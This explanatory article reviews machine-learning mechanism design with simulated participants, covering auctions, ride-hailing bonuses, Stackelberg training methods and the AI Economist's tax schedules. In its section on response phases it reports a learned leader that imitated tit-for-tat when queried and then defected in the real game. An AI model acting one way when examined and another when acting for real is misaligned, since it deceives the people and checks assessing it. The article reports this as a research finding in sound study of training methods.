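# Designing incentives with learned simulators of agent populations

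## Designing incentives with simulated participants

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a good collective result. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what participants get based on what they do, such as a tax schedule, an auction format, or a formula for sharing a common fund. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have worked on choosing these rules by simulation. They build a model of the participants, let an algorithm try a very large number of rules on it, and take only the winning rule to real people. The method is cheap and fast, but its success depends on whether the modelled participants behave as real ones would under rules that nobody has yet tried.

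### Rules, responses and the designer's objective

Suppose a seller has one item, and each of several buyers privately knows what it is worth to her. In a first-price auction, the buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A buyer would gain nothing by bidding her full value, so she bids less. How much less depends on her guesses about the other buyers. With three bidders whose values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, each bidder in theory bids two-thirds of her value in equilibrium.

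In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a buyer's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. Suppose she values the item at $50. Bidding $60 instead of $50 changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between $50 and $60, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding $45 changes it only if the best rival bid is between $45 and $50, and then she misses an item she could have bought at a profit. Bidding $50 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do. This gives buyers a reason to bid their true values, which the seller then learns. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine-learning work in this area, notes that economists have applied similar principles to the clearing houses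 that match organs with patients and pupils with schools.

Results this clean are rare, and even the revenue-maximising auction for two bidders and two items is only partly solved, according to Tacchetti and colleagues. The guarantees also assume rational bidders. People in laboratory experiments do not always bid rationally, and a seller who wants to forecast revenue needs to account for this. In second-price auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin ran in the early 1990s, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% were equal to it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this result as a benchmark.

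The general problem fits on one line. The designer chooses rules *m* to maximise

E[*W*(*m*, *a*)]

where *a* is what the participants do and *W* scores the outcome. The score can be revenue, the sum of everyone's payoffs, or some balance of wealth and equality. The expectation E averages over what the designer cannot know in advance, such as the participants' private tastes and skills, plain luck, and the noise in human choices. Once the designer has fixed *m*, the participants face a game among themselves, the subgame, and *a* is how they play it. Every change to *m* creates a new subgame and so, in general, a new *a*. A tax office that doubles a rate will not usually double its revenue.

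*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats incentive design as optimisation on two levels. On the inner level, each participant picks the behaviour that maximises its own reward, given the incentives. On the outer level, the designer picks incentives to maximise social welfare, given the behaviour that results. The inner level is the hard part because the designer has no formula for how participants respond to incentives.

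### Why live trials are a poor way to search

The obvious way to find out how people respond to a rule is to impose it on some of them. A live trial uses real participants, so there is no need to show that they are realistic. Few methods are better for comparing two or three candidate rules, but testing thousands this way would be too expensive.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide a common fund among four players so that the players would vote for its rule over a rival one. Their live experiments used 4,776 participants, plus about 4,000 pilot datasets, and recruitment took roughly eight months. Each session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. Training the network took 10,000 updates, each using 512 simulated groups that played ten rounds under both rules and then voted. This required about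 five million groups, or 20 million simulated players. Paying that many real players the maximum £8 each would have cost about £160 million.

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data because it improves a policy by trial and error, adjusting it towards whatever has raised a numerical reward. Each adjustment is small and the reward is noisy, so learning takes many trials. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used a billion training samples to learn tax schedules for a simulated economy with four agents.

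Time is a separate obstacle because people adjust to a new rule gradually. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed Uber drivers in 36 US cities over 138 weeks in which the company repeatedly changed its fares. When fares rose, drivers' hourly earnings went up immediately. Drivers then worked longer hours, passengers took fewer trips, and each driver spent more of the day waiting. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings were back near their old level. A trial that ended in week two would therefore have recorded a pay rise that had mostly disappeared by week ten. If each candidate rule takes eight weeks to test, a city can try about six a year.

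Some rules also do damage. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. In six of the centres, chosen at random, the principal announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late pickups in those six had averaged 8 a week per centre. They climbed for several weeks and averaged about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, and the average over the last four weeks of the study was nearly 19. The other four centres showed no such change. Gneezy and Rustichini think parents had feared some unspecified consequence of being late too often, then learned from the fine that the worst was a small bill. They do not claim that every fine works this way, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.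 Still, a three-month trial left the centres with more late pickups than before, and cancelling the fine did not reverse the increase. The stakes are far higher with taxes or welfare payments, and Zheng and colleagues list ethical objections among the reasons governments can seldom experiment.

### The basic loop

Simulated participants replace real ones during the search for a rule, but not in the final trial. The designer starts by collecting records of how participants acted under a range of mechanisms. She uses these to fit a simulator, a model that takes a mechanism as input and predicts what participants will do and what will follow. An algorithm then proposes a rule, computes *W* from the behaviour the simulator predicts, and adjusts the rule, repeating these steps perhaps millions of times. If the simulated participants are also still learning, nested training schemes keep the algorithm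 and the participants from constantly readjusting to each other's changes. When the rule stops improving, the designer freezes it and tests it on new people, alongside some sensible alternatives.

Koster and colleagues followed these steps, and they point out that the last one produces new data for repeating the process. The new data matter because the designer needs a good model of how people behave under the final rule, but can observe that behaviour only once she has the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of designing mechanisms around real human behaviour. The first round of data always comes from other rules, often worse ones, and during training the simulated players will face payoffs that no real player in the data ever saw.

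### Three kinds of simulated participant

Researchers have filled the simulator with three kinds of participant, and each kind rests on a different assumption about people.

A reward-maximising agent is a program that learns, usually by reinforcement learning, to maximise a payoff that the researcher has specified. In Zheng and colleagues' economy, for example, an agent's payoff rises with its money and falls with its labour. The agent uses no data on real behaviour. Such agents are attractive because they adapt to any rule. If the tax schedule changes, they learn new behaviour that suits it. Using them to predict how people will respond assumes that the payoff captures what people care about and that people pursue it competently. Yang and colleagues defend these agents as an approximation to the limited rationality of real people and firms, but the approximation can fail badly. An agent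 whose payoff counted only money and convenience would have responded to the Haifa fine by arriving late less often, and a designer relying on it would have recommended the fine.

A virtual player learns to imitate recorded human choices. Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how many coins a person would put into the common fund in the next round, given what everyone had contributed and received so far. This captures habits, generosity and mistakes without anyone having to specify them, but it assumes that patterns in the old data will continue under the new rule. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation can perform poorly outside its training data and that it misses cases where a whole group shifts from one stable state to another, as with the telephone, which few people wanted until many people had one.

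The same technique can imitate artificial agents, but success there is weak evidence that it can predict people. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, built a simulator that infers each participant's hidden traits, such as skill or preference, from past behaviour and uses them to predict how the population will respond to a mechanism. A designer trained partly in this simulator reached a given level of performance in fewer steps than designers using several standard methods, and its final performance was higher. But the "real" population in these tests consisted of rule-following or reward-maximising programs, eight in one task and four in each of the others. The result shows that training in a simulator can save data when participants' behaviour is learnable.

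The third kind is the language-model persona, a language model prompted or tuned to act as a described person, such as a retired teacher on a fixed income. This approach assumes that the model's training text contains enough about how people behave and that a prompt can bring it out. Shah and colleagues tested a plain version in which the bidders received a value and an instruction to maximise profit but no biography. They put five models released in 2024 and 2025 through seven auction settings and compared the bids with human benchmarks they had reconstructed from published experiments. More than 1,000 auctions with the main model, GPT-4o, cost under $400.

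The models often made different kinds of errors from people. In the second-price auction, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. Three of the five models did preserve the ranking of auction formats by difficulty, straying further from theory in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. GPT-5-mini, the one model that reasoned at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes in the sealed-bid auctions where buyers knew their own values, so it was little use as a guide to human mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that a designer can use such bidders to predict which of two formats people will find harder, but not how far or in which direction people will err. That is a serious limitation for anyone who has to set a tax rate or the size of a bonus.

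Economists have simulated populations since the 1990s with agent-based models, in which the researcher writes the behaviour by hand: a driver goes home after earning $150, or a household spends 90% of its income. With these models, economists no longer had to rely on equations they could solve only for very simple economies, and many of the pioneers deliberately avoided assuming strict rationality. But Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods that extract games from simulations, object that such models are too flexible, since a researcher can produce almost any outcome by choosing the right behaviour rules. Hand-written rules are also poorly suited to designing incentives. A driver programmed to go home at $150 will do so under every bonus scheme the designer tries. In newer simulators, behaviour comes from optimising a payoff, from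 human records or from a language model, so it can change when the incentives do, though not necessarily in the right way.

### The fidelity problem

Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches real behaviour. Designers most need it under rules that are absent from the data. A simulator can fit every observation perfectly and still predict behaviour under those rules poorly.

A hypothetical ride-hailing platform values each extra hour a driver works at $10. It pays a bonus of *b* dollars per hour on the extra hours only, so it gains 10 − *b* dollars on each. When it tried bonuses between $0 and $2, each driver worked 4*b* extra hours a week. A simulator fitted to these records predicts 4*b* hours for any bonus, so the forecast weekly gain per driver is (10 − *b*) × 4*b* dollars, which peaks at $100 when the bonus is $5. But drivers have families, other jobs and a need for sleep, and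 none will work more than 12 extra hours a week.

| Bonus per extra hour | Forecast hours | Forecast gain | True hours | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 | $36 | 4 | $36 |
| $2 | 8 | $64 | 8 | $64 |
| $3 | 12 | $84 | 12 | $84 |
| $4 | 16 | $96 | 12 | $72 |
| $5 | 20 | $100 | 12 | $60 |

The platform adopts the $5 bonus and gains $60 per driver, less than the $84 it would have gained at $3 and the $64 it was making at $2 before the optimisation. Checking the simulator against the existing records would not have caught the mistake, because the simulator was exactly right between $0 and $2. An optimiser picks the bonus with the highest forecast, so it tends to pick one where the forecast is too high. Simulating drivers as reward maximisers would have led to the same choice if the researcher had left sleep and family out of the payoff. A small trial at $5 would have exposed the error.

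A ceiling on hours is about the simplest way behaviour can change outside the data. In the Uber markets that Hall and colleagues studied, a 10% rise in fares cut the share of working time drivers spent carrying passengers by about 7%, partly because so many drivers chose to work more. If the bonus had a similar effect, an extra hour would be worth less than $10 to the platform once every driver offered one. A simulator fitted to each driver separately would miss this effect even if it modelled the 12-hour limit correctly.

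## Training a designer against simulated responses

Searching for a mechanism in simulation means solving a Stackelberg game, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. A leader commits to a strategy, and the followers observe it and then respond. In incentive design, the designer is the leader, the mechanism is her strategy, and the participants are the followers.

Commitment can be valuable in itself. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of two friends who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 units of happiness from a shared meal at her favourite, 1 from a shared meal at the other place, and 0 from eating alone. If neither commits, they could settle on either restaurant, but if one commits to her favourite, the other does best by joining her.

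Write *B*(*m*) for the participants' response to a mechanism *m*. The designer still maximises E[*W*(*m*, *a*)], with *a* now drawn from *B*(*m*).

The textbook choice for *B* is an equilibrium of the subgame, in which no participant could gain by changing only her own behaviour. But a subgame can have several equilibria, and people may not reach any of them. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets *B* be any procedure that turns a mechanism into behaviour, including a learning program that never settles into an equilibrium. The resulting mechanism can then be called optimal only against the chosen *B*.

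### The nested loop

The direct way to solve this two-level problem is to use two nested loops. In the inner loop, the simulated participants learn under a fixed mechanism until their behaviour settles. In the outer loop, the designer adjusts the mechanism and restarts the learning. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) describes a general version. An optimiser picks a candidate mechanism, a solver finds an approximate equilibrium among the participants, and the resulting score guides the choice of the next candidate. The optimiser needs only the scores, so the designer doesn't need a formula linking the mechanism to behaviour.

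Researchers use the name "empirical mechanism design" for mechanism design in which the participants' game comes from a simulation. They give the simulated participants a limited list of strategies, run the simulator on combinations of those strategies, estimate the average payoffs, and look for an equilibrium in the resulting model. Wellman and colleagues trace the name to a 2006 study of a trading competition in which software agents had bought far too many supplies. The study's researchers simulated higher storage costs to see whether they would stop the overbuying. Higher costs reduced purchases, but no cost within the range the researchers considered reasonable solved the problem.

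That study covered only five storage costs, and each needed its own game model. The computation required grows quickly when the participants are neural networks that learn from scratch. If they need 100,000 practice rounds to adapt to a mechanism and the designer makes 10,000 updates, the search takes a billion rounds. Most of the methods below are attempts to shorten this inner loop of practice without losing the information it provides.

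### Why learning at the same speed fails

The obvious shortcut is to let the designer and the participants learn at the same time. In the earlier example, a hypothetical ride-hailing platform gains $10 from each extra hour a driver works and pays a bonus of *b* dollars for it. Suppose the driver's payoff from *h* extra hours is *bh* − *h*²/8, where the second term represents fatigue. The driver does best by working 4*b* extra hours, but takes several weeks to adjust.

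At a bonus of $2, the driver works 8 extra hours and the platform gains $64 a week. A trial-and-error algorithm now tests $1 for a week. The driver has barely reacted, so the hours are still about 8 and the gain rises to about $72. Because the gain rose, the algorithm cuts the bonus again. If the bonus had stayed at $1, the hours would have fallen to 4 and the gain to $36, but that loss takes weeks to appear, and by then the algorithm is testing a different bonus. Once the bonus and the extra hours are both zero, raising the bonus for one week brings in nothing, so the algorithm doesn't learn to raise it. If the bonus happens to stay up long enough for the hours to recover, cutting it becomes profitable again. Meanwhile, the driver is trying to learn how to respond to a bonus that keeps changing.

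Yang and colleagues showed the same problem in Escape Room, a small game for simulated agents. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1 point. The designer can pay agents up to 2 points for an action. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best plan pays each lever-puller slightly over 1 point. The three agents who leave earn 30 points, the two at the lever lose 2, and the designer pays out about 2, for a net total of about 26. A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning alongside the agents succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to tune the method. The designer's reward in each episode contained no information about the payments it made in that episode, because the agents changed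 their behaviour only afterwards.

### Followers who respond at once

Reinforcement learning can also fail when participants adapt instantly instead of slowly. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved this for the case where a solver computes the participants' best response to each new mechanism and they play it from the first step. Their proof uses a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or defects. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

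| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

In a single round, the follower does better by defecting, whatever the leader does. Over many rounds, the leader can change this by committing to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the follower's previous move. The follower now does best by always cooperating, and the leader earns 0 per round, the highest payoff available.

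A reinforcement-learning leader has to learn to punish defection. If it plays tit-for-tat, the follower never defects, so the leader never experiences punishing or its benefits. If it plays any other strategy, the follower defects every round, whatever the leader does in that round, so punishing earns the leader −3 and forgiving earns −2. The leader therefore learns to forgive, drifts away from tit-for-tat and ends up with −2 per round. The proof covers two basic reinforcement-learning methods, and changing the learning rate or the amount of exploration does not help.

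A tax office could have the same problem. If the threat of an audit keeps everyone honest, the office never sees what the threat is worth, and each audit looks like an expense with no benefit if people cheat anyway. The office doesn't know how people would have behaved without the threat. Evolutionary methods avoid the problem because they compare whole strategies by their total reward, which is 0 for tit-for-tat and −2 for forgiveness. In Gerstgrasser and Parkes's experiments, an evolutionary leader learned to play well against instant followers.

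### Putting the response inside the episode

The Stackelberg POMDP turns the game between leader and followers into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who acts step by step and sees only part of what is going on. It makes the followers' adaptation part of the leader's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the leader to take that adaptation into account.

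Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, the followers' learning procedure queries the leader, either through practice games or by asking directly what it would do in a given situation. The leader answers but receives no reward. In the reward phase, the followers' behaviour stays fixed while everyone plays the game once, and the leader collects its reward. In the repeated game above, one query is what the leader does after a defection. If the leader answers "defect", a full game of cooperation follows, so the algorithm can credit that answer for the good result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an update based on the reward phase alone can, on average, make the leader worse.

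The construction works only if the leader behaves the same way in both phases. Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave one leader an extra input that revealed which phase it was in. It learned to imitate tit-for-tat during the queries, which induced the follower to cooperate, and then to defect throughout the real game. The Stackelberg POMDP prevents this by making the leader's action depend only on the history of the current game, not on earlier queries. Under that restriction, the best policy in the constructed problem is also the best commitment against the chosen response procedure.

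If the leader earns reward while the followers are still learning, it may prefer a mediocre rule that they learn quickly to a better one that takes them longer. This is a mistake if only the final outcome counts, but a designer may have good reason to care about the transition. The Good Shepherd, an earlier method for designing mechanisms, counts rewards earned during learning, with human participants in mind. Followers should also start learning from scratch under each new rule. In the restaurant game, saving time by letting the follower keep what it learned under the previous rule could leave both players stuck at the follower's favourite restaurant.

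These guarantees concern how the problem is set up, and the learning algorithm may still miss the best policy. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in a sale of one item to two buyers. Each buyer first sent one of two possible messages, and the seller then offered the buyers take-it-or-leave-it prices in turn. When each buyer had two possible values for the item, all 25 training runs found a mechanism that always gave it to the buyer who valued it most. The mechanism's expected value was 0.440, compared with 0.380 for the best possible mechanism without messages. When each buyer had six possible values, no run reached the maximum, but the learned mechanisms still did better on average than any mechanism without messages.

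A harder test involved two simulated sellers on an online platform. Each set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that can settle on high prices without agreement between sellers. The platform chose which sellers to display based on their prices, without knowing their costs. The learned display rules gave consumers an average surplus of 0.697, 8.4% more than the best fixed price cap. But five of the 25 runs did worse than the cap, and a hand-designed rule with two price thresholds gave 0.736.

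The best learned rules scored 0.755. One of them beat the hand-designed rule because it steered the sellers more reliably as they learned. When costs were low, all 25 new simulations under the learned rule reached the desired price, compared with 20 of 25 under the hand-designed rule. This advantage depends on how Q-learning explores, and sellers using different software might respond differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not resolve whether they would, and warn that an optimised leader may exploit errors in the simulated followers.

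### One follower for many rules

The response phase can be very long, since the followers may have to learn from scratch in every episode. Gerstgrasser and Parkes avoid most of this learning by training one follower, which they call a meta-follower, on many randomly chosen rules. It receives a description of the current rule along with its usual observations, so it learns how to respond to a range of rules. The description consists of the leader's answers to a fixed list of questions. In the repeated game, three questions are enough: how the leader starts, what it does after cooperation, and what it does after defection. They then freeze the trained follower and train the leader. The response phase now lasts only as long as it takes to ask the questions.

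Across 12 repeated two-player games, this method converged in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. With Q-learning followers that restarted for each episode, the leader needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the games it had not reached the best result after 2 million. The Good Shepherd achieved similar final scores after 1.28 billion steps, but its published results do not include learning curves, so it may have reached those scores earlier.

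A meta-follower is useful only if it responds properly to rules the leader might choose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this before training leaders in a version of the video game Space Invaders where two players trade bullets. The frozen buyer bought all five bullets at prices up to 0.5, then fewer as the price rose, and none at a price of 1. The leaders they then trained used their power of commitment as expected in theory, and the price averaged 0.656 when the seller led and 0.235 when the buyer led. But the method works only for rules that a few answers can describe. They have also developed it only for a single follower, leaving to future work the case of several followers who also respond to each other, which is usual in a market or a tax system.

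A related shortcut from empirical mechanism design does handle several participants. In *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, Gatchel and Wellman (2025) train one neural network to predict payoffs across a range of mechanisms. They test it on an auction for advertising slots on a search page. Advertisers bid, see the provisional result and try to revise their bids, but a revision succeeds only some of the time. The publisher wants to find the reserve, a minimum requirement for bids, that brings in the most revenue. With a single model, the publisher can compare many reserves without running new simulations for each one.

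Gatchel and Wellman compared two versions of the network. One predicted a strategy's average payoff over all the private information a bidder might have. The other took one bidder's private information as an input and averaged over its possible values afterwards. Both were accurate for reserves within the training range, but only the second version stayed accurate beyond it, an ability that a designer needs when searching for new rules. They measured accuracy against new runs of the same simulator, so the results don't show how well either version would predict real advertisers.

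### Differentiating through the participants' learning

Yang and colleagues instead used a designer that calculates how a small change in the incentives would alter the participants' next learning step, and how much that alteration would be worth. It does this without waiting for the participants to finish learning.

Let θᵢ be the numbers that determine participant *i*'s behaviour, such as the weights of a neural network, and let η be the numbers that determine the incentives. The participant takes one step towards a higher personal reward *J*ᵢ:

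θ̂ᵢ = θᵢ + α ∂*J*ᵢ/∂θᵢ

The participants then play a new episode with their updated behaviour, and the designer takes its own step:

η′ = η + β [ Σᵢ (∂θ̂ᵢ/∂η)ᵀ ∂*W*/∂θ̂ᵢ − ∂ψ/∂η ]

Here α and β are the step sizes, *W* is the designer's score after paying for incentives, and ψ is the amount it pays. The term ∂θ̂ᵢ/∂η measures how the incentives changed what participant *i* learned, and ∂*W*/∂θ̂ᵢ measures how much a change in that participant's behaviour affects the designer's score. The final term is the direct cost of more generous incentives. This is called a meta-gradient because it is a gradient taken through another gradient step.

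In the ride-hailing example with α = 1, an extra dollar of bonus adds one hour to the driver's next step, and each hour is worth 10 − *b* dollars to the platform. The platform also pays the extra dollar for every hour the driver already works. At a bonus of $1 and 4 hours, the estimated net gain from another dollar is 9 − 4 = 5, so the platform raises the bonus, where the simultaneous learner would have cut it. At $2 and 8 hours, the estimate is 8 − 8 = 0, and the platform stops. This estimate counts only the hour added at the next step, but an extra dollar eventually brings four more hours. In this simple model the best bonus is $5, which gives a weekly gain of $100 instead of $64. Simulating more learning steps would narrow the gap but take more computation.

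Yang and colleagues used a single step in all their experiments. This was enough in Escape Room, where the designer reached the best total with both five and ten agents. It also worked in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears waste. The designer rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. When the designer learned by ordinary reinforcement learning instead, both agents tried to collect apples and total welfare stayed low.

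In one run of a simulated tax economy, the designer looked only a short way ahead and first set taxes that made incomes almost equal. This raised its score at once, but productivity then collapsed as the agents learned that earning more added little to their after-tax income. The designer later changed the taxes, and productivity recovered.

The method also needs access to each participant's parameters and learning updates, which nobody has for human beings. Yang and colleagues suggest training imitations of the participants and differentiating through those instead, so the method again depends on how accurate the imitations are.

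### Learning the simulator and the designer together

The methods above assume that the designer already has a simulator of the participants and can run it as often as she likes. SWM-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, instead learns the simulator and the mechanism together, and it infers participants' hidden traits. These traits matter because people who look alike may respond differently to the same incentive. For example, a discount offered across town may attract an adventurous tourist but not a cautious resident standing in the same street.

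Each round of training starts with the designer applying its current policy to the real population and recording what happens. A network called the posterior trait tracker reads each complete record and infers the participants' traits with the benefit of hindsight. A second network uses these traits to predict what happens next. The two train together by minimising

Σₜ ‖ŝₜ₊₁(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ, ẑ) − *s*ₜ₊₁‖² + *c* · KL(*p*(ẑ) ‖ *U*)

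where *s*ₜ is the observed state at time *t*, *m*ₜ is the mechanism in force, ẑ stands for the inferred traits, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second measures how far the tracker's beliefs about traits are from treating every trait as equally likely, with *c* setting the weight. It discourages confident guesses that do little to improve the predictions.

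The posterior tracker needs the complete record, which does not exist while a mechanism is running. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a prior trait tracker to make the same inferences from the history so far. The designer can use its estimates to adapt the mechanism to people's estimated traits. The simulator also uses them to produce imagined trajectories, predicting one step, treating the prediction as the new state and predicting again. The designer learns from real and imagined records together, and then a new round begins with fresh real data. An early error in an imagined trajectory carries over into later steps, and these trajectories ranged from 5 steps in the simplest task to 1,000 in the tax task.

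Zhang and colleagues compared SWM-AP with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns no simulator, and with MBPO and Dreamer, which learn simulators but do not infer individual traits. The first task was to place five facilities on a grid so that the surrounding agents visit them as often as possible. The table shows averages over three runs of a larger version of this task with 32 agents, each with one of two hidden traits.

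| Method | Final reward | Training steps to reach a reward of 6.43 |
|---|---|---|
| SWM-AP | 6.62 | 274,667 |
| Dreamer | 6.57 | 300,800 |
| PPO | 6.55 | 353,600 |
| MBPO | 6.43 | 433,600 |

SWM-AP needed 22% fewer steps than PPO, but its final reward was only 1% higher. MBPO needed more steps than PPO, so learning a simulator does not always reduce the number of steps.

In the team task, each of four agents produced one kind of resource but could store only another, so an agent earned nothing unless its team included a producer of the kind it could store. Larger teams cost more to maintain. The designer regrouped the agents every ten steps without knowing who produced what. SWM-AP again learned fastest and earned the most. In the tax task, it matched PPO on productivity and achieved greater equality, while MBPO increased equality but greatly reduced productivity. The agents in the tax task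 kept learning throughout, although the mathematical justification for SWM-AP assumes that a participant with a given trait always responds to a given mechanism the same way.

The team task also revealed a weakness in the trait tracker. Late in an episode, it could predict an agent's next move from its recent movements without inferring what the agent produced. The tracker identified agents' types more accurately when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on the opening moments, when it had few earlier movements to rely on. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a simulator has captured the traits behind people's choices. A model that relies on recent habits may fail when a new mechanism changes them.

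All the participants in these tests were artificial, so the results show that fewer samples were needed but give no evidence about how well the simulator would match real people. Using SWM-AP with people would also be difficult, because each round of training needs new data from the real population under the designer's latest policy. A city that can test six fares a year could complete very few rounds.

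## The AI Economist and its tax schedules

The AI Economist, a project of Salesforce Research and Harvard University, searched for good tax schedules in a simulated economy of reward-maximising agents. A neural network designs the taxes and learns at the same time as the agents. Zheng and colleagues released a first version in April 2020 and published a revised one in *Science Advances* in 2022. Earlier machine-learning work on mechanisms had mostly produced auctions in which truthful bidding was the best strategy, so the simulated bidders had nothing to learn. Under an income tax, agents do have to learn, because the reward for working depends on the tax rate. Later studies built on the project, including *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which compares reinforcement-learning agents with generative ones.

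### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

The main version of the economy has four agents on a map of 25 by 25 squares, which water mostly divides into quarters. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and agents collect them by walking onto those squares. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns the agent coins and blocks the square for the others. In the 2020 version, the four agents earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house, depending on their skill. They can also trade wood and stone on an open market for up to 10 coins a unit. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps.

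An agent's payoff is

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − *L*

where *C* is the coins it has and *L* is the total effort it has spent. With η set to 0.23, each extra coin is worth less than the one before. For the least skilled agent, a house adds about 3.9 units of payoff when it has 100 coins, but only 2.3 when it has 1,000. Building takes 2.1 units of effort and collecting the materials takes at least 0.4 more, so the richer agent does better to stop.

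The agents learned to divide the work into roles that nobody had programmed. In a typical run without taxes, the two least skilled agents only collected materials and sold them. The most skilled agent bought materials and built almost full time, and the remaining agent built a few houses early and then switched to collecting.

### Taxes and the objective

At the start of each tax year, the designer sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, choosing from rates spaced five percentage points apart. A marginal rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. The brackets copy those of the US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000, so the lowest ends at 9.7 coins and the highest starts at 510.3. At the end of the year, the agents get all the revenue back in equal shares. The designer can see the agents' incomes and the market but not their skill or effort, and it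 must apply the same schedule to everyone.

Its main objective is equality times productivity:

*W* = [1 − Gini × *N*/(*N* − 1)] × total coins

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The factor *N*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of agents, makes equality 0 when one agent has everything. If four agents finish with 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins, the Gini coefficient is 0.25, equality is 67% and *W* is 667. A tax that reduces the total to 900 coins but raises equality to 80% is better by this measure, with a *W* of 720. *W* does not include effort. For the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues also trained designers to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs, which includes effort and gives more weight to agents with less money.

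### Staged training

Because the designer and the agents learn at the same time, training can easily fail. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by introducing the difficulties one at a time.

In the 2022 version, the agents first practise for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for effort gradually rises to its full level. If they faced the full penalty from the start, they would lose payoff on almost everything they tried and learn to do nothing. Taxes come next, with a cap on the marginal rate that rises from 10% to 100%. Early in this phase, the training method pushes the designer to choose rates almost at random. The agents can see the current rates, so they learn to respond to many schedules, much as Gerstgrasser and Parkes's meta-follower does.

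The designer begins to optimise in earnest after about 30 million steps. When Zheng and colleagues started it too early, it did not improve, partly because the agents' clumsy behaviour gave it misleading feedback. Even with all the stages in place, its score varied widely early in training.

All the agents share one neural network and behave differently only because they observe different things, such as their own skill and position. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that no agent can therefore learn a behaviour earlier or better than its competitors. Real taxpayers, by contrast, vary a good deal in how well they understand the tax code.

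### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at income *z* as

τ(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + α(*z*)*e*(*z*))

A higher rate at *z* raises money from everyone who earns more than *z*, but it discourages people who earn about *z*. *G* is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people above *z*, relative to an extra coin for the average person. α is larger when more people earn about *z* relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly income responds to tax: if *e* is 0.4, people who keep 1% less of each extra coin earn about 0.4% less. If *G* is 0.4 and α is 1.5, the best rate is 50% when *e* is 0.4, 31% when it is 0.87 and 12% when it is 3.

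Zheng and colleagues first tested whether their method could find the right tax schedule in a one-step economy where the formula should be exactly right. In this economy, 100 workers with different hourly wages each choose their hours once, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's wage. A worker's payoff is after-tax income minus 0.0005 × *l*^3.5, where *l* is hours worked. The hours that maximize this payoff are proportional to (wage × share kept)^0.4, so the elasticity is 0.4. The trained designer's schedule was nearly the same as the formula's, with no significant difference in welfare.

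In the 2020 version of Gather-Trade-Build, the trained designer's tax schedule scored 1,664 on equality times productivity, 16% more than the 1,435 under the Saez formula, the next best. Compared with no taxes, the designer's schedule raised equality from 39% to 57% and reduced production from 3,285 coins to 2,907.

Trade explains part of the advantage. Under the Saez rates, the most skilled agent collected more of its own materials and bought less from the others, which lowered total output and the incomes of the less skilled. In the 2022 version, when the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, although their incomes never reached that bracket, because the top agent bought less from them and at lower prices. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response does not affect another's income, so it does not account for this effect.

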